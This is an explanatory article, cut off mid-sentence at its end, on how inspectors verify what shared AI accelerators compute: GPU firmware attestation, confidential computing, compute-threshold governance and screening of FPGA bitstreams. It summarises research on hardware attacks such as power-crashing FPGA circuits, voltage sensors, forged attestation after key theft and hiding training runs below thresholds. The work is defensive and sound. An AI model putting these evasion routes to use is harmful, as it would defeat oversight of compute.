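# Inspecting the firmware and configuration of shared AI accelerators to find out what they compute

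## What a configuration contains and what an inspector wants to learn from it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which it does far faster than an ordinary processor. Data centres run thousands of accelerators, and often more than one customer uses the same chip. Before an accelerator can do useful work, someone must load firmware onto it (the low-level software that starts a device and manages its hardware), install a driver on the computer that houses it and choose its settings. In one family of accelerators, a file even defines the circuits. A chip's configuration is everything that people load or set before a job starts.

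An inspector can read this configuration to try to work out what the chip computes. The inspector may be the company that rents out the chip, a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body. How much the inspector can infer depends a good deal on the kind of chip.

### Three kinds of accelerator

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally used to draw images and are now the most common AI accelerators. Their circuits are fixed, and they run whatever programs, called kernels, the user's software sends them. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and the next might add up the results. Fixed-design AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), are less general than GPUs but faster at matrix arithmetic. The two are much alike for an inspector, because the hardware stays the same and the programs sent during the job determine what it computes.

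Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) consist of small configurable logic elements, configurable wiring between them, and blocks for input and output (Zeitouni, Dessouky and Sadeghi, 2020, *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud*). A designer describes a circuit in a hardware description language, and a synthesis tool turns the description into a netlist, a list of components and their connections. Another tool assigns each component to a place on the particular chip and chooses the wires that join them. The last step writes the result to a binary file called the bitstream. This file sets the contents of the lookup tables (small memories that return a fixed output for each combination of inputs), the storage elements, the voltage levels of the pins and the routing of the wires (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA*). Loading a new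 bitstream turns the same chip into a different circuit. Because of this flexibility, an FPGA needs more chip area and power than a fixed circuit that does the same job, and it runs more slowly.

### What goes onto the chip, and when

At power-on, a GPU runs its boot firmware, which starts the device firmware on small controllers inside the chip. These controllers manage functions such as clocks, power and memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey drawing here on an earlier report from the research organisation RAND, describes how NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, protects its firmware. The manufacturer burns keys into the silicon, and the chip checks the firmware's signature before running it. Next, the host computer loads the driver, through which all other software reaches the accelerator. An administrator may then divide the chip into partitions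 or switch on confidential computing, a hardware isolation that hides a customer's code and data from the machine's operator. The kernels, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the data arrive only when the job starts, after all these steps.

On a cloud FPGA, the provider usually reserves one region of the chip, called the shell. Ahmed and colleagues list its usual contents as control logic, a memory controller and the connection to the host. The customer's circuit goes into the remaining area, called the role. The provider can change the FPGA's configuration during operation through partial reconfiguration, which loads a new bitstream into one region while the rest of the chip keeps running.

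| Item | When it arrives | Where it exists | Part of the configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Power-on | All three kinds | Yes |
| Device firmware | Power-on, or together with the driver | All three kinds, in varying amounts | Yes |
| Driver | Start of the host computer | All three kinds | Yes |
| Modes and partitions | Before a job | Mainly GPUs and fixed-design chips | Yes |
| Bitstream | Before a job; with partial reconfiguration, also between jobs in one region | FPGAs only | Yes |
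| Kernels or compiled programs | During the job | GPUs and fixed-design chips; some FPGA designs | No |
| Model weights and data | During the job | All three kinds | No |

On a GPU or TPU, the last two rows hold nearly everything that distinguishes training a new model from answering customers' questions with an old one, but an inspection of the configuration does not cover them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists this gap as an open research problem. Assuming the system software can be verified, the problem is how to verify the workload's code and the location of the model and data when the operator may be disguising them. An FPGA's configuration gives the inspector more information because the bitstream specifies the circuit itself. But that circuit can be a programmable processor that takes its instructions from memory,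 in which case the inspector faces the same problem as with a GPU.

### Ways of sharing an accelerator

In the simplest arrangement, tenants, who are customers running work on hardware that someone else owns, use the accelerator one after another. Each new tenant may bring a new configuration, so evidence about one tenant proves little about the next. Data left in memory also matters. The research system *Funky* (2025), which manages FPGAs in a cloud, wipes the board's memory before the next application gets it.

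Providers also divide one GPU among several tenants at once, because the chips are expensive and idle capacity earns nothing. NVIDIA offers two methods. Multi-Instance GPU splits the chip into hardware partitions, and the Multi-Process Service lets kernels from several programs run side by side with only software keeping them apart. Depending on the method, the tenants still share memory buses, caches or the power supply, and the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that this sharing weakens the isolation between them. The partition layout shows an inspector the number and size of the slots but nothing about the programs inside them, and a power reading for the whole chip combines the power use of several tenants.

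Several tenants could in principle share an FPGA, each loading a circuit into a separate region. Zeitouni and colleagues explain that, unlike sharing an ordinary processor (a CPU), this also creates security problems at the physical level, because tenants can build whatever circuits they like while drawing on the same power supply. Researchers have used that shared supply to spy on another tenant's circuit, disturb its results and stop it from working.

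Despite the volume of research on this kind of sharing, it is unclear whether anyone sells it. In 2020 Zeitouni and colleagues wrote that cloud architectures did not use it. The commercial services they examined, including Amazon's F1, reserved the whole FPGA for one customer for the period paid. Ahmed and colleagues found the same in 2022 and attributed this to security concerns. The evidence for later years is indirect. The prototype of *Funky* still runs one application per FPGA because the standard runtime software for Xilinx chips provides a single reconfigurable slot, though its developers point to research platforms with several. This makes an unnoticed commercial launch unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

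It also matters who picks the bitstream. Some providers rent out the bare FPGA and let tenants load their own designs. Others sell a finished service, such as a machine-learning accelerator, and don't let tenants change the circuit.

### Five claims

"What is this chip computing?" is too coarse a question to check. It breaks up into claims that call for quite different evidence, and they get harder in roughly this order:

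1. **This is a genuine chip of a known type.** A secret key inside the chip can answer a challenge that a counterfeit cannot. The type matters for everything later, since it fixes how many operations the chip can perform in a day.
2. **It runs a known, unaltered configuration.** The usual evidence is attestation, a report signed by a key in the hardware that lists cryptographic hashes of what the machine loaded. The inspector compares these with published values.
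3. **The configuration cannot damage the hardware or spy on other tenants.** This is chiefly a worry about FPGAs, where a hostile design can cause short circuits or pick up traces of a neighbour's activity. Providers can examine a design for such features before loading it.
4. **The workload is of the declared kind**, for example inference (running a finished model) and not training (making or altering one).
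5. **Nothing else ran.**

Claims 1 and 2 are about identity, so an inspector can settle them by comparison if the keys and reference values are sound. Claim 3 requires analysing what a file would do once loaded, but the file is at least available to analyse. The evidence for claim 4 is in the kernels and data rather than the configuration. Claim 5 is a negative statement about every chip over the whole period, so a gap in the records can undermine it even if every existing record is accurate.

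The last two correspond fairly closely to Baker and colleagues' distinction between checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check requires accounting for the known data centres and finding hidden ones, and only the first of these could ever involve reading a chip's configuration.

Even proposals aimed at claim 5, that nothing else ran, tend to establish something slightly weaker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps record a hash of all traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and check it against the declared work. The paper acknowledges that the taps do not directly stop a secret job from running inside, but stop its results from getting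 out unnoticed. That would be enough for many purposes. The scheme relies on a guarded building and inspected cables, not on firmware.

### Why AI governance asks for the harder claims

Claims 1 to 3 are enough for a cloud provider protecting its hardware and its customers. Governments and treaty designers want claims 4 and 5, because the rules they write or propose concern what people do with chips.

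Existing law works mainly through compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

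Such a check would need both of the harder claims. The inspector has to tell training apart from inference, because only training counts towards the threshold, and has to know about every piece of a training run, because the threshold applies to the total. Ansari cites a RAND calculation on BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Even accurate labels on every job would not have revealed the total.

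Proposed international agreements go further and would forbid some workloads outright while leaving others unrestricted. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish running a model from modifying it on the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also relies on the distinction between permitted inference and prohibited large-scale training.

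The draft's own figures show that claim 5 allows little slack. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, and 10,000 would reach it in a little over one day, ignoring the losses from coordinating more chips. A large data centre could therefore commit a violation in one long weekend of unexplained use.

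Another reason is strategic. O'Gara and colleagues argue that developers who suspect their rivals of breaking a rule will fear falling behind if they follow it themselves, and that claims outsiders can verify would ease this pressure.

Few of the proposals rely only on the chip's own software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and three include firmware that stops the chip from working normally without a valid licence. If verification leaves doubt, the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient falls back on switching the hardware off and checking that it stays off.

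### How ready the tools are

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four readiness levels: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development (plausible but without working prototypes), and speculative. Two of the mechanisms are directly relevant to claim 4.

Workload attestation would let a developer prove a property of a job from inside a protected area of the chip, for instance that its total compute stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model or the data. Ansari puts this in the third grade, as requiring research and development. One reason, which Ansari takes from an earlier report, is that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several GPUs, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. This limitation may soon be outdated, as Ansari adds that NVIDIA had indicated support in its next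 generation. The susceptibility of protected areas to side-channel attacks, which read secrets from power use or timing, is an older problem and will probably last longer.

Workload classification infers the kind of job from outward signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. It is rated deployable now where the operator cooperates and near-term where the operator tries to deceive. The first rating rests on classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That accuracy is good for a statistical survey but poor grounds for an accusation, since the classifiers would mislabel about 50 jobs in a data centre running 1,000.

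The "near-term" half looks optimistic. By Ansari's own account, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against workloads built to fool them, so it is hard to know that only engineering remains. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume the opponent is a well-resourced state and expect classification from signs like power consumption to be difficult. They think it is more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same data centre.

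Ansari rates remote attestation, the mechanism behind claims 1 and 2, more highly. The rating is "near-term" where attestation builds on the commercial technology already in chips like the H100, but drops to "requiring research and development" where it must work against a state that has physical possession of the chip.

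## Establishing which firmware and configuration a chip has loaded

A software report of which firmware a machine has loaded proves little, because altered software can return any answer. Remote attestation instead relies on a small part of the chip that the machine's other software cannot change. This part measures each component by computing its hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file. Nobody knows how to produce two different files with the same hash under the hash functions in use. The chip signs the hashes with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

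An inspector still has to trust the key built into the chip and the first code the chip runs. Engineers call the two together the root of trust.

### How an NVIDIA GPU reports its firmware

NVIDIA documents the process only in outline. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Gu and colleagues instrumented the open parts of the driver for an H100, intercepted its messages to the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

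At the factory, NVIDIA burns a device identity key, a secret unique to each GPU, into fuses on the chip. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for this key, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

The GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware in stages, and each of its internal processors starts only after an earlier stage has verified its code. The first code to run is read-only. Some boards add an external security controller that checks the first processor's firmware a second time. Part of the firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the card. The rest comes with the driver, which passes it to the GPU for checking. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

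Signed boot ensures that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but an inspector also wants to know which release it is. The GPU therefore signs a report with a second key, the attestation key, and the device identity key signs a certificate for its public half. The GPU derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a GPU that boots different code at this stage gets a different key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can return, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.

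The verifier is the program that examines the evidence on the inspector's behalf. It needs five certificates to get from the report to a key that it already trusts:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular chip |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the authority that signed the device identity certificate |
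| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier discards it because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

An operator might still save a good report, change the firmware and send the saved report later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a new random number for each challenge, and the GPU includes it in what it signs. A correct nonce shows that the GPU signed the report after the challenge, but it is little evidence of what the GPU ran in the hours before or after. Between a good report in the morning and another in the evening, the operator could have reset the GPU, run different firmware and reset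 it again. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so an inspector interested in a whole month has to arrange for repeated challenges or some other evidence of continuity.

The report contains 64 measurement records. Each gives the type of measurement, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier uses to look up the reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. In NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, for example, the manifest for one H100 driver is named NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. After checking the manifests' own certificates, the verifier compares the measurements with the permitted values. If even one doesn't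 match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The name "driver manifest" is misleading because the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, along with the VBIOS and the fuses, but not the driver on the host. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains this to a user who had loaded a modified kernel driver (the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system) and was surprised that verification still passed.

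### The virtual machine around the GPU

Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing works only with a CPU that can isolate and measure a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical one. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Tenants want the feature mainly to keep their data from the provider, but it also gives an inspector a second signed report.

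Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how a security processor on AMD's chips measures a virtual machine while assembling it in memory, one page at a time. For each page it computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, access permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Every step takes in the result of the one before. One changed byte, or the same pages in a different order, therefore gives a different final digest. In a typical launch the digest covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small initial file system and the starting state of the CPU. TDX follows the same principle with different details.

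The CPU and GPU reports must still be combined, and Intel (2026) describes how its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, does this. Software in the virtual machine collects a report from the CPU and, through the driver, another from the GPU. Intel's service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, which returns its result as a signed token. Intel then issues a single token containing both results.

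Intel warns that GPU evidence alone is not a complete solution. A tampered driver cannot forge the GPU's signature, but it negotiates the keys that protect all traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and it could leak them to an outsider. Only the CPU's measurement can expose such a driver, and only if the measurement covers the driver file. Customers can easily check one processor and not the other. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, for example, presents the check of a GPU's VBIOS as an additional step that customers carry out with a separate tool.

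The GPU report does not cover the tenant's own software. The CPU report covers it if the tenant built it into the image that the CPU measured at launch. Programs are often stored on a disk instead, and Asad and colleagues note that the launch digest omits file systems mounted from disk, code downloaded over the network and any changes during operation. A tenant can extend the coverage by having the measured kernel check a single root hash for the whole disk. A Linux feature called dm-verity then checks each block of the disk against that hash. This would let an inspector verify a training program stored on the disk. Neither report would cover GPU kernels that the program downloads or compiles while it runs. Research on attesting a program's execution path tries to narrow this gap.

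The CPU's report also has room for 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. They can hold the verifier's nonce, or the hash of a longer document containing further claims by the virtual machine. The hardware signs these bytes without examining them. If the virtual machine claims in the document that it only serves answers from a finished model, the signature proves that it made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the software that wrote the document.

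### Other parts of the board

GPUs in a large system exchange data through switches, and these run firmware that no GPU report covers. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* sets out what has to be attested separately on one component of such a system, the switch tray of the GB200 NVL:

| Source of the report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware image |
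| Root of trust for the FPGA | The FPGA's bitstream |
| Root of trust for the CPU's boot firmware | The boot firmware (UEFI) |
| Root of trust for each of two switch chips | The switch firmware |
| TPM, a standard security chip | The operating system's boot loaders and some boot settings |

Apart from the TPM, these are small external security chips, each with its own signing key and a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA. Each covers both of the flash memories that store its component's firmware, so a different image stored in the second memory would also show up.

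The FPGA's bitstream is reduced to a hash, like everything else on the tray. An inspector with the right reference value can confirm that the FPGA holds the bitstream NVIDIA released, but learns nothing about the circuit it describes. The comparison is possible because this bitstream is a fixed part of NVIDIA's product. If a tenant loads their own circuit onto a rented FPGA, there is no vendor-published hash to compare it with.

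The management controller collects and forwards the reports from the external roots of trust. It can't forge them because it lacks the keys, but a compromised controller could withhold one, so the inspector has to know in advance which parts should report. The tray's command-line tool treats the nonce as optional, and the controller generates one if the caller omits it. An inspector who wants proof that a report is fresh should always supply the nonce.

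Published reference values are less complete for settings than for firmware. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes values for each release, but only those that stay the same on every machine. Settings that legitimately differ between installations have no published value, so the inspector would need a baseline from an earlier visit. NVIDIA also has a public reference service. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that the service has separate entries for GPU drivers, GPU VBIOS versions, network-card firmware and switch BIOS versions.

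### From one GPU to eight

Gu and colleagues could test only one of the eight H100s in their server. Ansari and older papers report the same single-GPU limit, which no longer holds.

NVIDIA lifted this restriction in two steps. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, it introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns several linked GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine. The mode covers eight GPUs and four switches, and attestation measures both, but NVIDIA left the NVLink connections between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA says that on the next generation, Blackwell, its HGX B200 and B300 systems support up to eight GPUs with these links encrypted.

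Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confirm that this works in practice. They ran eight B200s in a virtual machine under Intel TDX, with encrypted links, and compared each job with the same job in ordinary mode. With a well-configured system, serving a large model on all eight GPUs was about 3% slower, and training was 10 to 13% slower. In NVIDIA's own tests on B300s, serving throughput fell by 1 to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid measured performance and did not examine whether the protection resists attack. They also found that the protected mode disables NVIDIA's kernel profiling by design, so inspectors who use this mode to get signed evidence lose one way to observe the job.

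The experiment used a single server, whereas a frontier training run uses far more hardware. Intel's service accepts evidence for at most eight GPUs per request. Checking every GPU in a 10,000-GPU data centre once would therefore take at least 1,250 successful requests, and the inspector would still have to establish that the list of GPUs was complete.

### One match and one mismatch

Suppose an inspector challenges an H100, and the report gives the driver version as 550.54.15. The signature, certificates and nonce are valid. A record for the firmware that the driver loaded matches its reference value, but a record for part of the hardware configuration does not.

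Even finding which record didn't match may take some work. Version 1.0 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote verification service included a list of the mismatched records, with their measured and expected values. The claims listed for versions 2.0 and 3.0 give only success or failure for the measurements as a whole, so the inspector may have to compare the report with the manifest record by record.

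The match shows that when the GPU signed the report, it had loaded exactly the firmware that NVIDIA built for this release. The GPU therefore has any flaw that researchers have found in that release. The inspector can't conclude anything about the workload from the match, because the hash would be the same whether the GPU was training a model or serving it.

The mismatch shows that a component differs from everything the manifest permits, but not by how much, because changing one bit alters a hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole file. Tampering could explain the mismatch, but so could a documented memory repair. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by programming fuses that permanently switch off the affected channels, which changes the measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise this change as legitimate, and the driver in this example is on NVIDIA's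 list of affected versions.

NVIDIA advises installing a newer driver. An inspector should save the first report before agreeing to this, because the new driver also changes the firmware, and the GPU's earlier state will be lost. If a second report, made after the update, passes, a memory repair is a plausible explanation for the first failure, and the operator should be able to produce a record of the repair. The pass doesn't prove that the first failure was innocent, though. If the second report also fails, a memory repair no longer explains the failure, and the inspector should examine the card more closely. Even then, a wrong version or an unexpected setting is more likely than foreign code, since the GPU won't boot firmware without NVIDIA's signature unless someone has defeated that check. Neither result would show that the operator had run a forbidden job.

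### A matching hash and a reviewed program

A reference value comes from a file that somebody has declared acceptable, possibly without anyone having read it. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and point out that the hardware would report the correct hash of a virtual machine with a backdoor and give no warning.

An inspector can close this gap for the virtual machine by reviewing the source code, building the image from it, and using a public tool to compute the launch digest that the image should produce. If this matches the digest in the CPU's report, the machine started from the reviewed program. The build has to be reproducible to the byte, however, and a timestamp in one of the files or a library whose version the developers did not fix is enough to change the digest.

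There is no such route for the GPU's firmware, because most of it is closed. NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, and hosts them in its own repository. It also vouches for the hardware and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Others are free to write their own verifiers, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* encourages this for its networking products, but those verifiers would still compare the evidence with NVIDIA's values. Intel's local verifier for GPUs does the same, fetching both the manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA. The forum user who had modified the driver also asked whether anyone could reproduce the GPU measurements independently, but the reply did not answer that part.

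A customer who already trusts NVIDIA can accept the company holding all these roles. But a match with NVIDIA's reference value is much weaker evidence of what a chip has loaded for a treaty body with members who distrust NVIDIA or its government.

Outside researchers have only partly made up for the lack of source code. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of the GPU's internal processors signs the report, because a talk by NVIDIA engineers points to one and the company's patents point to another. They also read the entire 16-megabyte address range of the GPU's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, a firewall hid nearly all the registers, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what those fields do.

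Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's management processor, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data stays readable in shared memory. An attacker who controls the host could change this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. These weaknesses were in the design of the released software and required no altered files, so an inspector could not have found them by comparing hashes.

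All of this evidence also depends on the keys in the hardware staying secret. Asad and colleagues recount how researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, using software alone. With that secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version. AMD has since patched the flaw that gave them initial access. Researchers have also broken protections of this kind with physical access to the machine, and the designs largely rely on whoever houses the hardware to prevent such attacks. A stolen key is worse for an inspector than a failed check, because a forged report passes every test until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

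## Screening an FPGA design before it is loaded

A tenant's own circuit has no published hash to check against, so a provider that lets tenants load their designs onto an FPGA has to examine each design and decide whether to accept it. This screening addresses claim 3, that a configuration cannot damage the hardware or be used to spy on other tenants.

The main worry is that a design will switch a large part of the chip so fast that the current it draws lowers the supply voltage. This can cause errors in nearby circuits or shut down the whole board. The simplest structure that switches this fast is the ring oscillator, a loop that feeds a component's inverted output back into its input, so that the output flips as fast as the signal can travel round the loop. It can run at a few gigahertz, while FPGA designs usually run at a few hundred megahertz. Its speed also varies with the supply voltage,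 so even a single ring oscillator can be used to detect a neighbour's activity.

### From upload to operation on AWS

In *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (2021), La, Pham and colleagues tested the four barriers that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had put between customers and the FPGAs in its F1 service. They ran their experiments in April 2020, and AWS may have changed its checks since then.

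A customer prepares the circuit with Vivado, design software from the chip's maker, Xilinx. The customer then uploads a netlist to AWS that already specifies where each component sits on the chip and how each connection is routed. AWS does not accept finished bitstreams.

AWS begins by inspecting the netlist. It compares a hash to confirm that the file is intact, looks for loose wires that could tap into the provider's shell, and confirms that the shell itself is unchanged. It also refuses designs that read the chip's built-in serial number. Then it runs Xilinx's design rule checks. The Vivado release of the time had more than 5,000 rules severe enough to stop a design, but only three checked for loops. Xilinx wrote the rules mainly to catch designers' mistakes. If a design broke its timing or power limits, AWS reported the violation and continued.

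Next, AWS generates the bitstream itself. This prevents customers from editing a bitstream by hand to set the chip's internal switches so that they cause short circuits, possibly hundreds of thousands of them. Such short circuits would not appear in any netlist. AWS stores the bitstream, and the customer loads it through AWS's commands, with no direct access to the file or to the port through which it enters the chip. La and colleagues found no way around either of these barriers.

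The last safeguard is monitoring while the design runs. In the experiments, a warning appeared at 85 watts, and at about 105 watts the shell stopped the clocks that drive the customer's circuit. At 125°C the chip shuts itself down.

Nine malicious designs nevertheless passed the inspection. Once a design passes, AWS itself turns it into a bitstream and makes it available for loading, so the two middle barriers no longer help. Monitoring reacts too slowly, because a malicious circuit can raise its power demand from a few watts to hundreds within nanoseconds. With AWS's permission, La and colleagues crashed rented machines 96 times, and on average waited about an hour before they could start another. They concluded that providers should rely mainly on inspection before loading and use monitoring as a backup.

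La and colleagues ran their cloud experiments only on AWS, but they expected the same attacks to work at Alibaba, Huawei and Nimbix, which offered the same Xilinx chip behind the same rule checks. Microsoft's Azure uses both Xilinx and Intel chips, which they considered to have the same basic weaknesses. The screening procedure also gives the provider a readable copy of each customer's design, which some customers would rather keep secret.

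### Searching for known structures

The obvious remedy is a better set of rules. In 2018, Gnad, Rapp and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) built an early checker of this kind, which they likened to antivirus software. They described it in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. The checker converted the bitstream back into a netlist. They chose a small FPGA made by Lattice because others had already worked out its bitstream format.

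The checker then compares the netlist with three descriptions, or signatures:

- many loops that share one input signal, which could switch them all on together and crash the chip;
- a loop whose output leads to other logic, which could act as a voltage sensor (here a single loop is enough);
- a path too slow for its clock, which could also act as a sensor, because the value it delivers depends on the voltage at that moment.

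Gnad and colleagues tested the checker on one design that contained both a crash attack and a sensor based on slow paths, and it found both in about two minutes. They expected some false alarms but did not measure how often they would occur. Many legitimate designs pass data between parts that run on different clocks. These crossings look like timing violations without the designer's notes on them, and a netlist recovered from a bitstream does not include those notes. The checker also did not cover circuits that waste power without any loop.

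FPGADefender, from the same Manchester group that attacked AWS, applies this approach to the much larger Xilinx chips in data centres. It recovers the netlist from the bitstream or, in the version that La and colleagues describe, reads the uploaded netlist directly. It searches for loops through every type of component, including those that Xilinx's rules miss. It also looks for signals that drive unusually many components, for forbidden ports and wires and, in bitstreams, for short circuits. Another check estimates the worst-case power from glitches, the brief extra switching that occurs when a component's inputs change at slightly different times. Each check gives the design a score, and the provider sets the highest score it will accept.

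After 30 hours, the original Python version had not finished processing a design that filled the chip. A C++ rewrite took 90 seconds on the same design and 40 seconds on a nearly empty one. La and colleagues report these times but no rates of misses or false alarms. They also wrote an extra rule check for Vivado that catches every oscillator they had run on AWS.

This type of scanner can identify the structure that caused a refusal, which helps in a dispute with a customer. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of attack, and strict rules also block legitimate work. Refusing every design that runs faster than its rated speed would block one type of sensor, but it would also turn away some machine-learning customers who run their circuits this way. La and colleagues cite an experiment in which an inference circuit ran up to 40% above its rated speed without a substantial loss of accuracy.

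### Learning from examples

Attackers can also waste power with slightly modified ordinary modules, such as encryption circuits, that contain no forbidden structure. Several groups have therefore trained classifiers on harmless and malicious designs instead of writing rules. The classifiers differ mainly in their inputs.

Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty, in *Detection of Malicious FPGA Bitstreams using CNN-Based Learning*, plot the values in a bitstream as a curve, save the plot as a greyscale image and give it to an image classifier. This avoids recovering the netlist, which takes a lot of computing and needs different tools for each family of chips. Their longer paper, *Detection and Classification of Malicious Bitstreams for FPGAs in Cloud Computing* (2023), adds a second classifier for ring oscillators. Some ring oscillators have legitimate uses, for instance in random number generators, so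 a provider that blocked them all would also block legitimate designs.

**The netlist as a graph.** A netlist is already a network of connected parts, and Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *MaliGNNoma*, use a graph neural network, a type of model made for such data. They turn the netlist into a graph whose nodes are signals, constants and operations, and give each node a list of numbers (a vector) that encodes which of 37 types it belongs to. The network then updates every node from its neighbours:

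new vector of a node = MLP(its old vector + the sum of its neighbours' old vectors)

where MLP is a small neural network whose weights come from training. After two rounds, each vector reflects the circuit up to two connections away. The model combines the vectors into one description of the whole circuit and labels it benign or malicious. A third round made things worse, and accuracy fell to 77%, because nodes that have absorbed information from too many neighbours all start to look alike. MaliGNNoma also highlights the part of the circuit that contributed most to a verdict.

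**By-products of the build.** *Meta-Scanner*, by Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, uses five numbers that a provider can obtain while generating the bitstream. One is Vivado's estimate of power consumption, which is unreliable for many attack circuits, so the other four measure how repetitive the bitstream is and how much of the region it fills. Repetition is a useful sign because an attacker who needs thousands of oscillators will usually copy one small block across the chip.

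A Xilinx bitstream consists of frames, the smallest units that the chip can rewrite. Meta-Scanner compares the frames with those of a blank bitstream for the same region:

- utilisation = all frames − blank frames
- repetition = all frames − (blank frames + frames that occur only once)
- average frame frequency = the average number of times that each distinct non-blank frame occurs, divided by the highest such number
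- the spread of those numbers (their standard deviation), again divided by the highest

If a region has 100 frames, of which 40 are blank, 10 occur once and 50 are copies of one another, its utilisation is 60 and its repetition is 50. The 11 distinct non-blank frames occur 60/11 ≈ 5.5 times on average, so the average frame frequency is 5.5/50 ≈ 0.11. A value near 0 indicates a lot of repetition and a value near 1 very little.

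A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, classifies the design as high, medium or low risk. The provider refuses high-risk designs, loads low-risk ones anywhere and restricts where it places medium-risk ones. During training, Nassar and colleagues gave the high-risk class 200 times the weight of the low-risk class, so that the classifier's errors would more often block harmless designs than let attacks through.

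**Raw bytes.** BLADEI needs only the bitstream file, without a netlist or the manufacturer's tools. Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, count how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs:

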